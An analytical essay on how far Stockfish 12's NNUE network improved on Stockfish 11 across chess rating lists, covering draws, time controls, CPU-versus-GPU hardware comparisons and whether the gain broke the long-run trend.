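The next table gives the approximate thinking time per move at each time control. Times for games with an increment are based on 60 moves. The CEGT times for 40/4 and 40/20 are those used on an i7-4770K processor, which are two-fifths of the nominal times. The other computers differ, so the times are only a rough guide.

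| List | Seconds per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| FGRL, 60 s + 0.6 s | 1.6 | 66 |
| CEGT 40/4 | 2.4 | 108 |
| CCRL blitz | 3 | 110 |
| CEGT 40/20 | 12 | 95 |
| FGRL, 10 min + 6 s | 16 | 75 |
| CCRL 40/15, one thread | 22.5 | 44 |
| CEGT, 25 min + 8 s | 33 | 75 |
| FGRL, 60 min + 15 s | 75 | 51 |
| SSDF, eight cores | 180 | 18 |

The gains mostly shrink as thinking time increases. CCRL's 44-point gain is about 30 points below the results at the neighbouring time controls, or about 20 below after correcting for Bayeselo. It is based on only several hundred games, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The four-thread result is also consistent with this trend. With four threads, an engine searches perhaps three and a half times as much in 22.5 seconds, which brings it near the longest FGRL games. The same correction raises CCRL's 35 points to 42, close to FGRL's 51.

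The gap between CEGT's 95-point gain at 40/20 and CCRL's 44-point gain is harder to explain. Their time controls differ by less than a factor of two, and that difference should not by itself halve the gain.

There was a similar argument about the FGRL results, in which Stockfish 12's lead over Stockfish 11 fell from 75 Elo points at 10 minutes to about 50 at an hour. Mehmet Karaman saw this as a scaling problem, but Alayan Feh replied that longer games shrink all Elo differences. Stockfish 11's lead over Stockfish 9 had barely changed, at 66 points in the shorter games and 65 in the longer ones, but Feh thought the samples were too small to show a trend in either comparison.

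Earlier CCRL results give Kaufman's suspicion some support. The release note for Stockfish 11 claimed a gain of 150 points over Stockfish 8, the version that lost to AlphaZero. In November 2020, CCRL's four-thread list showed 103 of those points, or about two-thirds, with a margin of error of 23. For Stockfish 12, it showed 35 of about 130 points, little more than a quarter.

But measured gains may have begun to fall short of the developers' claims before Stockfish added the neural network. The developers claimed 50 points for version 11 over version 10, and CCRL measured a gain of 17. That measurement has a margin of error of 25 points, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that gains shrink as engines approach a level where most of their games are draws.

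The Fishtest results are evidence against bad scaling. The network won a larger share of the decisive games with eight threads at 20+0.2 than with one thread at 10+0.1. The eight-thread games involve roughly 13 times as much search, if the extra threads are as efficient as in the other tests, so the network's share should have fallen if its advantage faded with more search. The tests only go up to about blitz speed and would have missed a fault that appeared in much longer games.

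Feh suggested a better test, which is to measure how much more time the older version needs to play as well as the newer one. Draws cannot shrink that number, because equally strong versions score the same however many games they draw. In *Stockfish 12 dominating CCRL*, a thread started by RogerC (2020), Drost posted a result of this kind from a tournament that a user called Clementin had run on a laptop at 100 seconds plus 1 second a move. Two entries used a Stockfish build of 17 August with different networks. They ran on one thread each and scored 50.0% and 49.1% from 1,000 games. CFish 11a, a version of Stockfish 11 rewritten in another programming language, scored 49.25% on eight threads.

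The network thus made up for an eight-to-one disadvantage in threads and an even larger one in positions examined, at 1.4 million a second against 15 million. In the developers' test at 60+0.6, eight threads were worth 179 points over one, so this result suggests a jump at least as large as the one in the fast tests. However, the build was not quite Stockfish 12, and eight threads on a laptop may slow one another down.

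Uski noted under Schüle's September update that Stockfish 12 on one processor also ranked above Stockfish 11 on eight in CEGT's 40/20 list. Uski judged the network to be worth as much as quadrupling the number of processors. The comparison also shows how much the list compresses rating differences. If Stockfish 12 led Stockfish 11 by 95 points with both on one processor, then going from one processor to eight gained Stockfish 11 less than 95 points.

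Longer time controls shrank the measured gain, and draws are a proven cause. The network may also have a specific weakness at long time controls, but that remains a conjecture. Nobody in these discussions ran the test that could settle it, which would play the same two versions against the same opponents, from the same openings, at several time controls with thousands of games at each.

### Opponents and openings

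In CCRL's four-thread test, Stockfish 12's opponents had an average rating of 3347 and Stockfish 11's had 3338, so the choice of opponents did not obviously disadvantage Stockfish 12. The gap was wider in the SSDF results, where the opponents averaged 3465 for Stockfish 12 and 3393 for Stockfish 11. The rating calculation in principle adjusts for such differences, but the adjustment is only as accurate as the opponents' ratings.

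The difference between CCRL's two lists was larger. RogerC reported that Stockfish 12 won 540 of its first 695 blitz games and lost 2. That 89% score puts its average opponent about 360 points below it by the Elo formula, compared with 200 on the 40/15 list. In the thread, the tester Kai Laskos suggested that the many weaker opponents might have inflated Stockfish 12's lead over Leela on the blitz list. They could also have inflated its gain over Stockfish 11 if the new network was especially good at beating engines that the old version had often drawn with.

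FGRL's fastest list does not fit that explanation. Andrew Grant, who writes the engine Ethereal, commented under fastgm's announcement that he paid the list little attention because it was too much about beating the lower end of the field. Yet Stockfish 12 gained only 66 points on that list. Weak opponents alone therefore cannot explain why the gain was large on one list and small on another.

Against strong opponents in slow games, Stockfish 12 could have scored much higher only by winning games that it drew. Banks counted only two losses for it in 512 games on four threads. Its 76% score implies about 268 wins and 242 draws. To lead Stockfish 11 by 95 points on the ordinary Elo formula, it would have needed to score about 82%, which would have meant winning about 65 of the drawn games.

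Self-play can exaggerate gains, as it did for Leela's networks, and all the Fishtest figures come from games between versions of Stockfish. Fishtest measured a gain of about 130 points for the release at 60+0.6 or with more computing power. FGRL measured 66 at the same 60+0.6 but with a mixed field. The time control cannot explain that difference, but the computers and openings may also have differed. Kaufman's direct match gave 116 points, and CCRL's blitz list, which has a mixed field, gave 110 under similar conditions. Self-play may therefore have exaggerated the Fishtest figure, but this is not established, and any exaggeration in the blitz comparison was small.

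The choice of openings affects how many games end in a draw. Balanced openings produce many draws, and if an opening already wins for White, each engine wins its game with White and the results cancel out. The most informative openings leave White close to winning, so that a stronger engine can win with White and still draw with Black. Kaufman recommended such openings and estimated that the WILO gain is roughly twice the Elo gain they produce.

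His own match used an opening book chosen to produce few draws, but 60% of the games were still drawn. CCRL's 40/15 games started from positions eight moves into ordinary games, taken from two collections. Most of those positions are probably balanced, which should have lowered the measured gain. In October, the gain was 44 points with one collection and 40 with the other, but the number of threads also changed. Without matches at 40/15 between the same versions from both kinds of opening, nobody can say how much the openings lowered the gain.

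### Ten game pairs to one

According to the release note for Stockfish 12, it would typically win at least ten times more game pairs than it lost against Stockfish 11. A game pair is two games from the same opening, with each engine playing White once. The engine with more points across the two games wins the pair, and tied pairs do not affect the ratio. The release note did not include an Elo figure.

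For the network alone, Fishtest recorded how many points the new evaluation took from each pair:

| Points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1, one thread | 609 | 3,850 | 9,708 | 10,948 | 4,885 |
| 20+0.2, eight threads | 74 | 1,583 | 8,550 | 7,776 | 2,017 |

At the faster time control, the network won 15,833 game pairs and lost 4,459, a ratio of 3.6. At the slower one, it won 9,793 and lost 1,657, a ratio of 5.9. The Elo gain was about 90 points at both time controls.

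The pair ratio can be estimated from single games. Let $w$, $d$ and $l$ be the shares of wins, draws and losses. If the two games of a pair are independent, an engine wins the pair by winning both games, or by winning one and drawing the other. It loses the pair in the opposite cases. The ratio is then

$$\frac{w^2 + 2wd}{l^2 + 2ld} = \frac{w}{l} \cdot \frac{w + 2d}{l + 2d}$$

This gives 3.5 and 5.7 for the two Fishtest results, close to the counted ratios. When most games are draws, the second fraction is near 1, so the pair ratio is only slightly larger than the ratio of wins to losses.

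In Kaufman's match, Stockfish 12 won 36.0% of the games, drew 60.2% and lost 3.8%, which gave it an Elo lead of 116 points. By the formula, it would win about 12 pairs for each one it lost, which agrees with the release note. But an engine could also exceed the ten-to-one ratio with a much smaller Elo lead. One that won 10% of its games, drew 89% and lost 1% would win about 188 of 1,000 pairs, lose 18 and tie 794. Its score of 54.5% would correspond to a lead of only 31 points.

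A ten-to-one ratio is therefore compatible with both the large gains in fast games and a gain as small as CCRL's. It sounds more dramatic than either gain because it leaves out the level pairs, which make up nearly four-fifths of all pairs in the second example.

Stockfish's developers kept using the measure in later release notes. For version 13, they claimed 60 pairs won for each one lost against a year-old version of the engine, and a gain of at least 35 Elo points over version 12. For version 18, they reported four pairs won for each one lost against version 17, and a gain of up to 46 Elo points. The network's first test, in August 2020, had produced a pair ratio of 3.6, slightly lower than version 18's, but twice the Elo gain.

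## How can engines that need different hardware be compared?

A match between Leela and Stockfish compares hardware as well as programs, and testers have found no neutral way to separate the two effects. In a laptop tournament in August 2020, Leela ran on the graphics card and finished slightly ahead of Stockfish, which used only one of the processor's eight cores. With all eight, Stockfish would probably have finished ahead. Stockfish 11 and 12 are much easier to compare because both run on an ordinary processor. In games of a few minutes, Stockfish 11 needed about three to seven times as much thinking time to play as well as Stockfish 12.

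### Two kinds of chip

The lists' time correction for slower machines works only when every engine runs on the same kind of chip. Leela's network needs huge numbers of independent multiplications, and a graphics card performs thousands of them at once. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela can also run on a processor, but the early CCRL and TCEC results showed how much weaker it is there. If a tester runs both engines on a processor, Leela plays far below its best. Adding a graphics card helps only Leela, because Stockfish cannot use one. *Chess AI* concludes that testers can at best find rough equivalents between processors and graphics cards.

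Leela's speed also depends on the software that drives the graphics card. In October 2019 CCRL published results for Leela on an RTX 2080, including a win over Stockfish 10 by 94.5 points to 65.5, a lead of about 64 Elo points. In *CCRL 40/40, 40/4 and FRC lists updated (19th October 2019)* (2019), a reader asked whether the tester had turned on a faster mode that uses 16-bit numbers. The tester had, but Albert Silver still thought that Leela on such a card should beat Stockfish on four cores by more.

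Slowing both machines by the same factor would also change the result. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* found that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow hardware than conventional engines do. A pairing that seems fair on fast machines could therefore put Leela at a disadvantage on older ones.

### Choosing a standard

Price is the most practical standard for someone buying a computer. But prices can change while the chips stay the same, and a graphics card also needs a processor to run Leela's search, so it is unclear how much of the computer to count. Power draw is easier to measure, but it favours the chip from the newer manufacturing process. Choosing two chips from the same year removes most of that advantage, but one may still be much more expensive than the other.

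Another approach, which seems more neutral, is to give each engine hardware that can do the same amount of arithmetic. An anonymous commenter in the Lichess forum thread *alphazero is a hoax read* tried to apply this to AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. The commenter started from the number of operations a processor can perform in theory, then cut it repeatedly because Stockfish at that time used few of the processor's fastest instructions. The commenter roughly estimated that Stockfish would have needed about 2,000 cores to do as much arithmetic as AlphaZero. Such a machine would have cost far more than AlphaZero's and drawn far more power. Stockfish 12's NNUE uses some of those fast instructions, so the same calculation would give a different number of cores for that version.

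Blass (2019), in *about the term of equal hardware*, proposed rating a chip by the time it needs to complete a fixed chess task with the best possible software. The task could be counting all possible games of a given length from a position, or finding the shortest mate. Blass had read that graphics cards are good at counting games, and argued that if they were also good at finding mates, then Leela had better hardware than Stockfish in their matches. Another participant replied that every such comparison involves a subjective choice. The choice of task is one example, because counting games requires no evaluation of positions, while Leela uses its graphics card to evaluate them.

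The standard can decide which engine leads. Moisan-Plante, in *Lc0 J92-100, SFNNue, Allie Dev round-robin*, reported the laptop tournament in which Stockfish with NNUE on one thread kept up with the hand-written version on eight. Leela played in it too, on the laptop's RTX 2060 card. Each player had 100 seconds plus 1 second a move. Moisan-Plante later added a September version of CFish, the rewritten Stockfish, this time with NNUE:

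| Engine | Hardware | Positions per second | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFish of 5 September, NNUE | 1 thread | 1,600,000 | 33 |
| Leela, network J92-100 | RTX 2060 | 4,300 | 26 |
| Stockfish of 17 August, network SV-1705 | 1 thread | 1,400,000 | 8 |
| Allie, an engine with a Leela-type network | RTX 2060 | 50,000 | 6 |
| Leela, network SV-5300 | RTX 2060 | 90,000 | 5 |
| CFish 11a, hand-written evaluation | 8 threads | 15,000,000 | 3 |
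| Stockfish of 17 August, network SV-2257 | 1 thread | 1,400,000 | 0 |

Each engine played 1,200 games, and the ratings have published error margins of 8 or 9 points. One thread of this processor was therefore a fair match for the graphics card. Leela with its larger network led the better August Stockfish by 18 points, but the September CFish was level with Leela, winning 22 of their 200 games, losing 23 and drawing 155. The conditions slightly favoured Leela, because Moisan-Plante used newer graphics software that ran large networks about 30% faster than the standard release.

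When Drost quoted the tournament in RogerC's thread, Uski asked what was fair about one processor core playing against the 1,920 cores of an RTX 2060. The core counts aren't comparable, because a graphics card's cores are much simpler than a processor's. But Stockfish used only one of the laptop's eight processor cores.

A tester called mwyoung measured what extra cores add and posted the results in *CCRL flawed testing* (2020). At 2 minutes plus 1 second a move, Stockfish 12 on eight cores led the same program on one by 78 points over 200 games. For a development version of 5 October, the lead was 54. If these gains carry over to the laptop, three ways of matching the chips give three different results for the better August Stockfish:

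| Standard | Stockfish's share of the processor | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One core against one card, as played | 1 thread | Leela leads by 18 |
| Same speed ratio as in the AlphaZero match | about 2.7 threads | Stockfish leads by 8 to 19 |
| Each engine uses the whole of its chip | 8 cores | Stockfish leads by 36 to 60 |

The middle row spreads the gain evenly over the three doublings from one core to eight. Stockfish might gain less against Leela than against itself, and a laptop may slow down with all its cores busy. Even so, Stockfish would need only a third of the smaller gain to catch Leela. If the engines were matched by power draw, Stockfish could probably use at least the whole processor, since a graphics card of this class usually draws more than the processor does. Price gives no clear comparison because manufacturers sell the two chips together in one laptop.

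### The Leela ratio

The speed ratio in the table comes from a proposal on the Leela project's blog in July 2018. A post on a German computer chess forum, *Interessanter Blog-Artikel*, reproduces the text. It defines the "Leela ratio" as

$$R = 875 \times \frac{\text{Leela's positions per second}}{\text{Stockfish's positions per second}}$$

Testers can compare the hardware by multiplying Leela's speed by 875 and dividing the result by Stockfish's speed. The 875 comes from the first AlphaZero match, in which Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, so a ratio of 1 reproduces the balance of that match. A higher ratio favours Leela's graphics card over Stockfish's processor. Testers measure the two speeds by letting each engine analyse the starting position for a while and noting how many positions it examines per second.

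In the blog's example, a laptop ran Leela at 10,000 positions a second on a GTX 1070 card and Stockfish 9 at 1.41 million on one core. The ratio is 875 × 10,000 / 1,410,000, or 6.2, so Stockfish would need about six such cores to bring it close to 1. The tester who reposted the article had a slower card, a GTX 950M, and calculated a ratio of 1.5 against engines on one thread. He advised other testers to change the number of threads if their ratio was far from 1.

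The ratio assumes that the AlphaZero match was fair, which critics of the match disputed. A participant in *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"* (2019) called the ratio an arbitrary setting that lets AlphaZero beat Stockfish. The ratio also differs between AlphaZero's matches. In the 2018 match, Stockfish searched 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero 60,000, which would make the ratio 1,000 instead of 875.

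The formula also counts every position as equal work, although a large network needs far more computation per position than a small one. On Moisan-Plante's laptop, Leela's ratio against one Stockfish thread was 2.7 with the large network and 56 with the small one, which was 21 points weaker. A tester could therefore bring the ratio closer to 1 by loading a larger network, without changing the hardware.

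NNUE also distorts the ratio, because it slows Stockfish. With NNUE, the August version of Stockfish ran at 70% of the speed it reached with the hand-written evaluation. This raised the ratio from 1.9 to 2.7, as a faster graphics card would have done.

### Thirty-four times the computing power

*Chess AI* calculated a new exchange rate from the average speeds in a March 2021 TCEC cup final. Stockfish examined about 150 million positions a second and Leela about 140,000. The paper puts the rate at 1,084 Stockfish positions for each Leela position, presumably from unrounded speeds, since the rounded speeds give 1,071.

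The researchers needed this rate to interpret a test on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position famous for having baffled grandmasters at a tournament in 1987. In the corrected version, White can force mate in 15 moves, but only by sacrificing a piece while already behind in material. Stockfish 14 found the mate after examining 1.897 billion positions. Leela had not found it after 60 million. At TCEC's rate, the comparison is

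$$1{,}084 \times \frac{60 \text{ million}}{1{,}897 \text{ million}} \approx 34$$

Leela still failed even though, by this measure, extra time gave it 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. Stockfish had searched 32 times as many positions as Leela, however, so which engine had the advantage depends entirely on the exchange rate used to compare them.

For this puzzle, the conclusion would change only if the rate were badly wrong. AlphaZero's rate of 875 would still give Leela a 28-fold advantage, and the two searches would be equal only at a rate of about 32. Leela failed because it spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move and only 7.4% on the correct one. When the researchers played the correct move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. At the paper's rate, Leela's 5.5 million positions are equivalent to 6 billion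 of Stockfish's, or 12 times as much computing as Stockfish used, although the paper presents this result as a strength of Leela's.

*Chess AI* explicitly assumes that TCEC chooses fair hardware for the two kinds of engine. There is little reason to treat TCEC's choice as a measurement, since a sponsor provided its processor machine. The rate also depends on which evaluation Stockfish uses. By March 2021 Stockfish had NNUE, with which it examines only 50% to 70% as many positions as it does with the hand-written evaluation. With the hand-written evaluation, the same machines would have given a rate of roughly 1,500 to 2,200.

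### What the testers chose

SSDF paired Leela's RTX 3060 Ti with opponents on an eight-core Ryzen 7 1800X. The card came out in December 2020 and the processor in 2017, so the pairing gave Leela newer technology. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05*, Leela led Stockfish 13 by 14 points. The same edition rates five engines both on the Ryzen and on the association's older test machine, a four-core Intel Q6600, which shows how much the choice of processor matters:

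| Engine | Q6600 | Ryzen 7 1800X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron 5.01 | 3330 | 3356 | 26 |
| Stockfish 9 | 3439 | 3476 | 37 |
| Pedone 3.1 | 3359 | 3423 | 64 |
| Booot 6.5 | 3359 | 3426 | 67 |
| Marvin 5.1.0 | 3218 | 3321 | 103 |

The differences between processors average 59 points, about four times Leela's lead, though each has a margin of error of 40 points or more. If SSDF had bought a new processor along with the new card, Stockfish 13 might well have finished first.

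CCRL had trouble comparing these engines because its volunteers own different machines. In early September 2020, its blitz list rated Stockfish 12 on one thread 50 points above Leela on an RTX 2080. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times warned in RogerC's thread that Stockfish 12 had not yet played any engine on that card, because the card belonged to another tester. The 50-point gap therefore came entirely from games against other opponents. Laskos expected Leela on that card to win a direct match against any alpha-beta engine on one thread.

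RogerC answered with a direct match from CEGT, in which Stockfish 12 on one processor won 11 games against Leela, lost 3 and drew 86. This 28-point Elo lead, with a margin of error of about 25, supports the order on CCRL's list, although a result from CEGT's graphics card does not apply to an RTX 2080.

Stranger still, CCRL's blitz list in October rated Stockfish 12 higher on one core than on eight. Only the eight-core version had played strong opponents that ran on graphics cards. As the list added other opponents, the eight-core version moved ahead, by 48 points according to the rating program Ordo. Modern Times expected CCRL's own program, Bayeselo, to give a lead of about 30. He said in *CCRL flawed testing* that the choice of opponents had mattered less before neural networks.

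H. G. Muller replied that with a correct rating model it should not matter. If network engines systematically do better or worse against one another than their ratings predict, one rating per engine is not enough. Muller suggested that each engine might then need two, one against alpha-beta engines and one against engines with neural networks. This could describe the results better but would not equalise the hardware, since both of Leela's ratings would be higher on a faster graphics card.

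TCEC used two machines. *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19* (Haworth and Hernandez, 2020) describes a processor machine with 88 cores and a graphics-card machine with four V100s and 32 processor threads. The processor machine also had better access to endgame tables, which it kept in memory, while the other read them from a solid-state drive.

After the season 19 final, TCEC played the last Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation, dated 31 July 2020, against both finalists over 100 games each. It lost 39–61 to Stockfish with NNUE, a gap of 78 rating points, and 41–59 to Leela, a gap of 63. The margins of error are probably around 40 points. The two Stockfish versions run on the same kind of machine, so the 78-point gap does not depend on how processors are matched with graphics cards. Leela's 63-point lead does depend on this, and would have been smaller if Stockfish had run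 on a faster processor machine.

### A speed test from before the networks

Even among engines that run on ordinary processors, NNUE made it harder to equalise machines. CCRL's testers time Stockfish 10 while it searches exactly 3,939,338 positions. According to *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)* (2020), they then calculate the time for 40 moves as

$$T = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \frac{t}{2{,}054}$$

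where $t$ is the machine's time in milliseconds. A computer that finishes in 1,500 milliseconds gets about 11 minutes instead of 15.

Stockfish 10's hand-written evaluation makes little use of instructions that process many numbers at once, while NNUE depends on them. A processor that is especially good at these instructions could therefore run NNUE faster than expected from its Stockfish 10 time, and the correction would give NNUE engines too much time on that processor. This is an inference from how the programs work, and nobody has yet shown the effect in the ratings.

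Two speed measurements suggest how large this effect could be. The chess site Lichess found that on older processors, which handle 128 bits at once, Stockfish could examine 2.25 million positions with NNUE in the time it took to examine 4 million with the hand-written evaluation, or 56% as many. On Moisan-Plante's newer processor, which handles 256 bits, the figure was 70%. If testers used Stockfish 10 to equalise these two machines, an NNUE engine would examine about 24% more positions on the newer one. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of 73 rating points for each doubling of time at 60+0.6, so this difference would be worth about 23 points. The two speed measurements used different versions and positions, so the true effect could be much smaller.

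Small differences in speed also affect ratings. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces the developers' estimate that each 1% of extra speed adds 2.1 points at 10+0.1 and 1.4 at 60+0.6. A 5% error in the correction would therefore shift a rating by 7 to 10 points in fast games.

Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, includes a new speed test that its developers describe as realistic and stable. If CCRL timed machines with a version of Stockfish that uses a neural network, it would adjust thinking times more accurately for NNUE engines but less accurately for the remaining engines with hand-written evaluations. It would still have no way to account for a graphics card.

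### What the network was worth in thinking time

Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 can be compared on the same hardware because neither needs a graphics card. Several results can be used to estimate the measure Feh proposed, which is how much extra time the older version needs to play as well as the newer one.

In August 2020, several people tested NNUE on one core against the hand-written version on more. In *Progress of Stockfish in 6 days* (2020), Uski reported that NNUE scored 53.5 out of 100 against Stockfish 11 on four cores, and Kaufman reported that it beat Stockfish 11 on seven threads by 90 points to 80. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, but they agree with Moisan-Plante's larger tournament.

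Eight threads are not quite as good as eight times the thinking time, because the threads duplicate some of one another's work. Stockfish's developers measured 82% efficiency in games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move. At that efficiency, three doublings of threads are worth about 2.5 doublings of time, so eight threads are worth about 5.5 times the thinking time. An earlier test, *Stockfish 8*, found the threads more efficient. One thread with 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move scored 51% over 3,000 games against two threads with half the time. Laskos calculated that the second thread was worth about 93% of a doubling in time. At that rate, eight threads would be worth about seven times the thinking time.

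The rating gains from the release tests give a lower estimate. Fishtest measured a gain of about 130 points at 60+0.6, where each doubling of time adds 73, so Stockfish 11 would need 1.8 doublings, or three and a half times as long, to match Stockfish 12. At 2 minutes plus 1 second, Stockfish 12 led by 116 points in Kaufman's match, while mwyoung found that Stockfish 11 gained 147 points from going to eight cores. By proportion, Stockfish 11 would need about five cores to catch up, equivalent to four or five times as long on one core.

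| Evidence | Time control | Extra time for the hand-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, 93 points | 10+0.1 | 1.6 to 2 times |
| Whole release, about 130 points | 60+0.6 | 3.5 times |
| Whole release, 116 points | 2 min + 1 s | 4 to 5 times |
| NNUE on 1 thread level with 8 threads | 100 s + 1 s | 5.5 to 7 times |

The first row is lower partly because it leaves out the other improvements in Stockfish 12. Each doubling of time is also worth more in such fast games. The developers' figures at 10+0.1 imply 131 points per doubling. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, fastgm measured a gain of 91 points when Stockfish 11 went from one thread to two, about the same as the network added.

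fastgm's test also shows why a single number of points per doubling is only an approximation. The gain fell from 91 points for the second thread to 81 from two threads to four, 66 from four to eight and 49 from eight to sixteen. The direct matches against several threads do not need this conversion, so they are better evidence, although most of them were short. None of the tests used games as long as SSDF's, where the answer could be different.

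Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* applied the same method to a longer period. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (2021), with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Better software was therefore equivalent to five doublings of computing in about eight years. By the estimates above, Stockfish 12 supplied around two of those doublings, though Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less and the network may have helped less at that speed.

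Hippke also compared two processors that each cost less than about $1,000, an Intel i7-4770K from 2013 and an AMD 5950X from 2021. Stockfish examined 10 million positions a second on the first and 78 million on the second, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings and software for five. Hippke estimated software's share at 50% to 70%, using rating points instead of doublings. The estimate is a range because CCRL measured Stockfish's gain over the period at 379 points, while the developers measured 631 in their tests.

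These factors apply to modern processors. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed also running new engines on old hardware to find out how much of their progress depends on bigger computers. NNUE would probably lose part of its advantage in such a test, because old processors lack the instructions that make it fast.

### Training does not count

A rating reflects only the computing that an engine does during its games. It excludes the months in which volunteers' machines generated Leela's training games, and the searches that produced the scores used to train Stockfish's network. This makes sense for someone who downloads an engine, since the trained network is free, but the omission matters to anyone who wants to know how much computing it took to make chess programs stronger.

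Training can also take computers away from rating games. In October 2020 the developer of the engine Igel was renting machines to train a network and had to give up computing capacity previously used for CCRL testing.

Hand-written evaluations also took a lot of computing time to develop, which the rating lists did not include, because programmers tuned them by playing enormous numbers of test games. With 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, a 60-move game takes about half a minute, so a 60,000-game test on Fishtest would keep one processor core busy for about three weeks. Stockfish's developers had run a great many such tests before they adopted a neural network.

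## Did Stockfish 12 depart from the long-run trend?

Stockfish 12 was about two years ahead of the earlier trend in the developers' fast tests, about four months ahead on CCRL's 40/15 list, and on trend on SSDF's list. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump as substantial only if it is at least ten years ahead of trend, and all three results fall far short of that. But ten years is a very demanding threshold for a chess engine. The case for calling the network a break from the trend is that the gain came quickly and from a single change.

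### Measuring a jump in years

A gain of 100 rating points is remarkable if engines had been improving by 5 points a year, and ordinary if they had been improving by 100. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technological progress, therefore converts each jump into years of earlier progress and subtracts the years that actually passed:

$$B = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $R_0$ and $t_0$ are the value and date of the previous point in a record, $R_1$ and $t_1$ are those of the new point, $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year, and $B$ is the size of the break in years. In AI Impacts' example, a technology had been improving by two units a year and stood at 600. Five years later it reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the break is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

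Subtracting the gain predicted by the trend from the jump, then dividing by the rate, gives the same result. At two units a year, the trend predicts a gain of 10 units over five years, which leaves an excess of 190 units, or 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a break of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a break robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, because a point can easily miss a line drawn through scattered data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events with robust breaks of more than a century and 53 with smaller or less robust ones. The researchers searched specifically for sudden jumps, so these counts do not show how common such breaks are.

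Estimating $r$ requires the most judgement. AI Impacts picks a period and divides the progress between its first and last points by the number of years. It also decides whether growth looks linear or exponential. Exponential growth makes little sense for Elo ratings because their zero point is set by convention. A rise from 1,000 to 1,100 is 10%, but if the testers added 500 points to every rating, the same rise would be about 7%.

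Counting in years has the clear advantage that $B$ stays the same if a list halves every rating difference, because the jump and the earlier rate both halve. This holds only if the list shrinks the new gain by the same factor as the older ones.

### Rybka and a new machine in 2008

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the test to the best program on SSDF's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The researchers assumed a linear trend and took the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them. They found no break of ten years or more, and the only smaller one they thought worth mentioning was a four-year break in 2008.

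The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year. In 2008 it reached 3238. That 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, 4.3 more than the one year that had passed.

A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead from Rybka 2.3.1 at the same time as SSDF had begun moving from a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor to a four-core 2.4 GHz Q6600. Grace's 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, separated the effects of the software and hardware changes by looking at the other lists and the other programs.

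The top ratings on CCRL and CEGT also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived, although neither list had changed its hardware, so the new program must have been much stronger. But 120 points of SSDF's 303-point jump came from its new hardware, because the average program on its list gained that much at about the same time without being rewritten. The other lists support this estimate, since their jumps were roughly 120 points smaller than SSDF's. The remaining 180 points or so came from Rybka 3.

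Grace also checked whether 120 points was a plausible gain from the new machine. It had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. CCRL's ratings for Rybka suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors and about 30 for the 64-bit system, which left between 0 and 30 of the 120 points for the faster clock. The estimate is rough, but it is consistent with a gain of 120 points.

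Rybka's 183-point jump excludes hardware gains, so it should be compared with a trend that also excludes them. The long-run trend of 57 points a year includes the effect of decades of faster machines. Grace thought hardware might account for about half of all progress in chess programs, although the estimates were very noisy. If so, programs alone had been gaining some 28 points a year, and Rybka's jump was equal to about 6.5 years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a break of about five and a half years. With hardware left in the trend, the same calculation gives 3.2 years of progress and a break of about two years.

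CCRL's own figures avoid the problem. A participant in Hair's forum thread, *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, posted an old snapshot of the 40/40 list. On four processors, Rybka 3 had 3229 points and Rybka 2.3.2a had 3128, a gain of 101 with a combined margin of error of about 28. The next engine, Naum 3.1, was 152 points behind Rybka 3. On CCRL's four-thread list in 2020, Stockfish 12 gained 35 points over Stockfish 11. Part of the difference comes from draws, which made up 34% of Rybka 3's games and nearly half of Stockfish 12's.

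### The calculation for 2020

The best series for the test is the CCRL 40/15 edition of 7 November 2020. It gives ratings, calculated together, for 21 official versions of Stockfish, from 1.4 to 12, each running on four threads. Banks posted the edition, and the Chessprogramming wiki gives the release dates of the later versions.

Stockfish 5 came out in May 2014 and has 3269 points. Stockfish 11 came out on 18 January 2020 and has 3481. That is 212 points in 5.64 years:

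$$r = \frac{3481 - 3269}{5.64} \approx 37.6 \text{ points a year}$$

Stockfish 12 followed 228 days later, or 0.62 years. The trend predicts 0.62 × 37.6, about 23 points. The list shows 35, so the excess is 12 points:

$$B = \frac{35}{37.6} - 0.62 \approx 0.3 \text{ years}$$

The gain has a margin of error of 31 points, equal to 0.8 years of progress at the long-run rate. Stockfish 12 could therefore have been from half a year behind the trend to a little over a year ahead of it.

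Stockfish 12's step also looks ordinary next to the others in the edition. Seven of the nineteen earlier steps between consecutive versions were larger, though two of them by only a point. Stockfish 8 gained 52 points over Stockfish 7 in ten months. Measured against the rate from version 5 to version 7, that was a break of 0.6 years, twice the size of Stockfish 12's.

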